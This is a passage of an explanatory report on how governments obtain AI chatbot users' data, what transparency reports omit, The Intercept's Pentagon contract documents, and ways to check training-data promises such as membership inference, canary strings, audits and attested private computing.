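| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's report for that period and the last from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The early 2025 figures are second-hand, from the blog post *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* (2026), which cites OpenAI's report, but they fit the trend. Non-content requests roughly doubled every six months until the end of 2025 and then nearly tripled.

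After the press reported a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, Stanford CIS (2025) predicted that requests would increase because other investigators would learn from the story what they could ask for. User growth probably also contributed to the increase.

OpenAI still receives very few demands for user data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, from 84 accounts. It disclosed account details in 146 of 224 cases and data in one of ten emergencies. Pfefferkorn calls the number of demands "shockingly minuscule" for a company whose weekly users exceed a tenth of the world's population. If OpenAI has 800 million users, 84 accounts would be about one in ten million.

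Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported 20 non-content requests, disclosing data in seven cases, and two content requests, disclosing data in both. It also reported seven requests to preserve the data of 29 accounts. OpenAI's table for the same period doesn't list preservation requests, although OpenAI accepts them too. However, Anthropic has been slower to publish. When it updated its transparency page on 23 July 2026, it gave figures for banned accounts up to June, but its latest report on government requests covered 2025.

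Companies with many products are harder to compare. Governments made 374,516 requests to Meta in the first half of 2025, according to the data site Voronoi. That is about 2,600 times as many as the non-content and content requests OpenAI received in the same months, but Meta's total doesn't separate its chatbot from its social networks. Google and Microsoft also publish company-wide totals, and neither appears to list Gemini or Copilot separately. Users of these chatbots therefore can't tell from the totals whether governments are requesting their conversations.

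### Why national security figures come in bands

OpenAI can't give an exact count of the national security requests it receives because US law lets companies publish these figures only in ranges. Each company chooses from several formats. It can report in ranges of 250 every six months if it combines all the requests into one total, or in ranges of 100 if it reports yearly, after a one-year delay.

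For July to December 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The number of accounts could be zero, or almost three times the 84 accounts whose content the company disclosed under ordinary legal process. The upper limit means that, if the report is accurate, no agency used such demands to make OpenAI hand over thousands of people's chats in those six months. It doesn't cover anything an agency intercepted without OpenAI's help.

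Anthropic uses the yearly format. Its reports for 2025 give a range of 0–99 for 2024, so users will have to wait until 2027 for the range covering 2025.

Some companies report "None" instead of a range. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, has done so for every half-year from the start of 2020 to mid-2025. A company that has never received a national security demand is under no gag order, so it can say that it has received none. But if it writes "None" one year and "0–249" the next, readers will guess that a demand has arrived. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend using the range from the start, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges don't suggest that either has received a demand.

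### What the counts leave out

The reports omit military sales and also the information that companies volunteer. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police in those three months, more than the 146 content requests it received in the previous six. Christakis found that companies' referral criteria and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

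Lawsuits between private parties are another gap. OpenAI (2026) handles civil subpoenas under a separate process. In November 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered it to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In a letter of protest quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI warned that anyone who sues an AI company could now demand chats on this scale. The order almost certainly covered more conversations than all the government requests in OpenAI's reports.

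A count of demands also gives little idea of how broad each one was. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes "reverse" searches, in which investigators ask a company to find whoever typed a particular prompt. In the known case, investigators already had prompts that an anonymous suspect had shared with an undercover officer, and the request was narrow. A broader one could ask for everyone who had discussed a certain protest. Pfefferkorn notes that after Google began complying with similar warrants for location data, they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. EFF wants chatbot companies to count bulk orders separately.

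### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

The best public record of military sales came from a lawsuit. The Intercept requested the Pentagon's AI contracts under FOIA, then sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, The Intercept reported on the more than 400 pages it received.

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify its redactions. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that run military operations. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which may contain the terms under which OpenAI can look for breaches of its red lines. The documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, where one would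 be most likely to appear.

The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from one of these documents, version P00003 of the contract. The things OpenAI had to deliver under it included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models for national security with such rates. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper on 6 February that accepted a version with that number.

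OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase was never in the signed contract. The government's lawyer withdrew an earlier confirmation that it was, then said days later that the document wasn't the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing" and offered to explain how the mistake happened, but then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

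OpenAI's denial is specific, since its spokesperson added that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the phrase. Inventing that detail would be risky during a court case over the documents. But The Intercept had asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as one. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, since it covers only the exact phrase in "active" contracts. A signed contract could cover much the same thing in other words.

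The wording matters because OpenAI relies on its models' refusals as one of its safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted a model that would discuss weapons and casualties, as any military planner would need. The signed page would show whether OpenAI agreed to anything like this.

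FOIA applies to federal agencies, not companies, so journalists can use it to find out what OpenAI promised the Pentagon but not to get OpenAI's training records. Dana can't use it to find out whether her chats helped train the model.

### Testing a model for one text

Researchers have tried to tell from a finished model whether a particular text was in its training data, a task called membership inference. The usual method relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text it was trained on.

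Suppose a tester gives a model Dana's letter to her landlord and finds an average loss of 2.1 per word. This could mean that the model trained on the letter, or only that complaints about boilers are easy to predict. The tester therefore trains several similar models without the letter. Their average loss on it is 2.3, but they vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The suspect model is one standard deviation below the average:

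(2.3 − 2.1) ÷ 0.2 = 1

About 16% of models that had never seen the letter would do at least as well by chance, so the result proves very little.

Published tests on large language models have had similar trouble. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the standard methods barely beat guessing in most settings. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a much stronger and more expensive method that involves training many comparison models. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method identified the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

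A large group of users might succeed where Dana couldn't. Suppose a test flags 5% of the texts a model trained on and 1% of those it didn't. If 1,000 people who had opted out each submitted a chat, the test would flag about 10 chats if the company had kept its promise and about 50 if it had trained on them all, a gap too large to be luck. But the group would need the model's exact probabilities, which consumer chatbots don't show. It would also need to be sure of the 1% figure. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders can't be sure of it, because they have no comparable texts that they know the developer left out.

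Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random text instead. Dana could pick a four-digit code at random and write "my complaint number is 4172" in chats that she has kept out of training. Suppose a later model ranked 4172 as the most likely code to follow "my complaint number is". A model that hadn't trained on her chats would have only a one in 10,000 chance of doing this, so it would be strong evidence that the model had trained on them, provided she hadn't used the code anywhere else.

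The test would probably not work for her. Models rarely memorise something that appears only a few times in their training data, so if the model couldn't reproduce the code, she would have learned nothing. She could also test only the public model, and she might be more worried about ChatGPT Mil, which she can't use.

### Independent audits

An auditor with access to the company's records could list the datasets and older weights behind the version the Pentagon bought. To check the opt-out, she could draw 3,000 opted-out chats at random and search the training files for them. If she found none, she could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 opted-out chats had been included. This estimate comes from a standard rule that divides three by the sample size. With a billion opted-out chats, up to a million could still be in the training files, so she would also want to inspect the software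 that filters them. She might find it hard to match chats that the company had stripped of names.

No leading developer is known to have published an audit of this kind. Companies often pay for security certifications such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines how they protect their systems, but the accountant doesn't have to check who buys a model or what data went into it.

An audit can miss a breach, as happened at Facebook. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside assessor for its privacy programme every two years. PwC found its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The public didn't learn how many people were affected until 2018. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and who mostly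 examines the company's own descriptions of its controls, may well miss what the company would rather not disclose.

### Private computing that a phone can check

A company could also design its service so that it never has readable copies of users' chats. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Meta has published a similar design called private processing. Such systems work roughly like this:

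1. The company publishes the software that its servers will run, with a fingerprint of each version in a public log.
2. When a server starts, a chip inside it calculates the fingerprint of the software that is actually running and signs the result.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the message so that only that server can read it. The server answers and then deletes the message.

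If the company secretly installed a version that saved chats, that version's fingerprint wouldn't be in the log and the phone would refuse to send anything. Dana wouldn't need to understand any of this, but she would rely on experts to read the published software. Abdalla reports that people from companies and campaign groups who discussed such systems stressed that the protection depends on how a company implements them. In 2025 academic researchers used inexpensive equipment to extract signing keys from widely used server chips, though they needed physical access to the machine.

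A chatbot company would also lose the ability to train on the chats or have staff review them for abuse, and participants in Abdalla's discussion acknowledged that keeping less data can make a service less accurate and less personal. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention" to some business customers but not to people with consumer accounts. Even for businesses, this is a contractual promise that their own computers can't verify.

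Private computing would make the promises not to sell chats or train on them almost unnecessary, because the company wouldn't have the chats. It wouldn't prevent the company from selling the Pentagon a model trained on data it had collected earlier.

### Regulators, lawsuits and securities filings

Regulators can demand records that users can't see. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about its models and its handling of consumer data, among other subjects, according to TRT World's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. These documents could show whether OpenAI respected its opt-out. Officials normally keep such records confidential unless they bring a case, so users may hear nothing if investigators find no breach, or find one and settle quietly.

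The penalty for a first breach can be light. Everalbum, for example, paid no fine. If a company then violates its settlement, the FTC can seek much larger sums, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. State attorneys general and privacy agencies can also seek or impose penalties under state law.

Private lawsuits can also force a company to produce internal records. A federal jury awarded $425.7 million to about 98 million Google users whom the company had misled about opting out of data collection, according to *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You*. Google said it would appeal. The award is only about $4.34 per user, but the total is large enough to concern a company's lawyers.

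None of this helps much with the promises about surveillance and the NSA. The FTC and the state attorneys general have no power over what military analysts do, and judges often dismiss suits over secret surveillance because the plaintiffs can't show that it affected them.

Companies that sell shares to the public also make statements to investors in a registration document. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under US securities law, investors can sue over an important false statement in the registration document, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A statement about user data or military customers therefore carries more legal risk there than in a blog post.

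The company has to disclose only what matters to investors, and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million over two years may be too small to qualify if the company's revenue is in the billions. Only investors could sue over an omission, and their compensation would depend on what they lost on the shares. Still, anyone can read the filings for free on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and look for statements about consumer chats and military customers.
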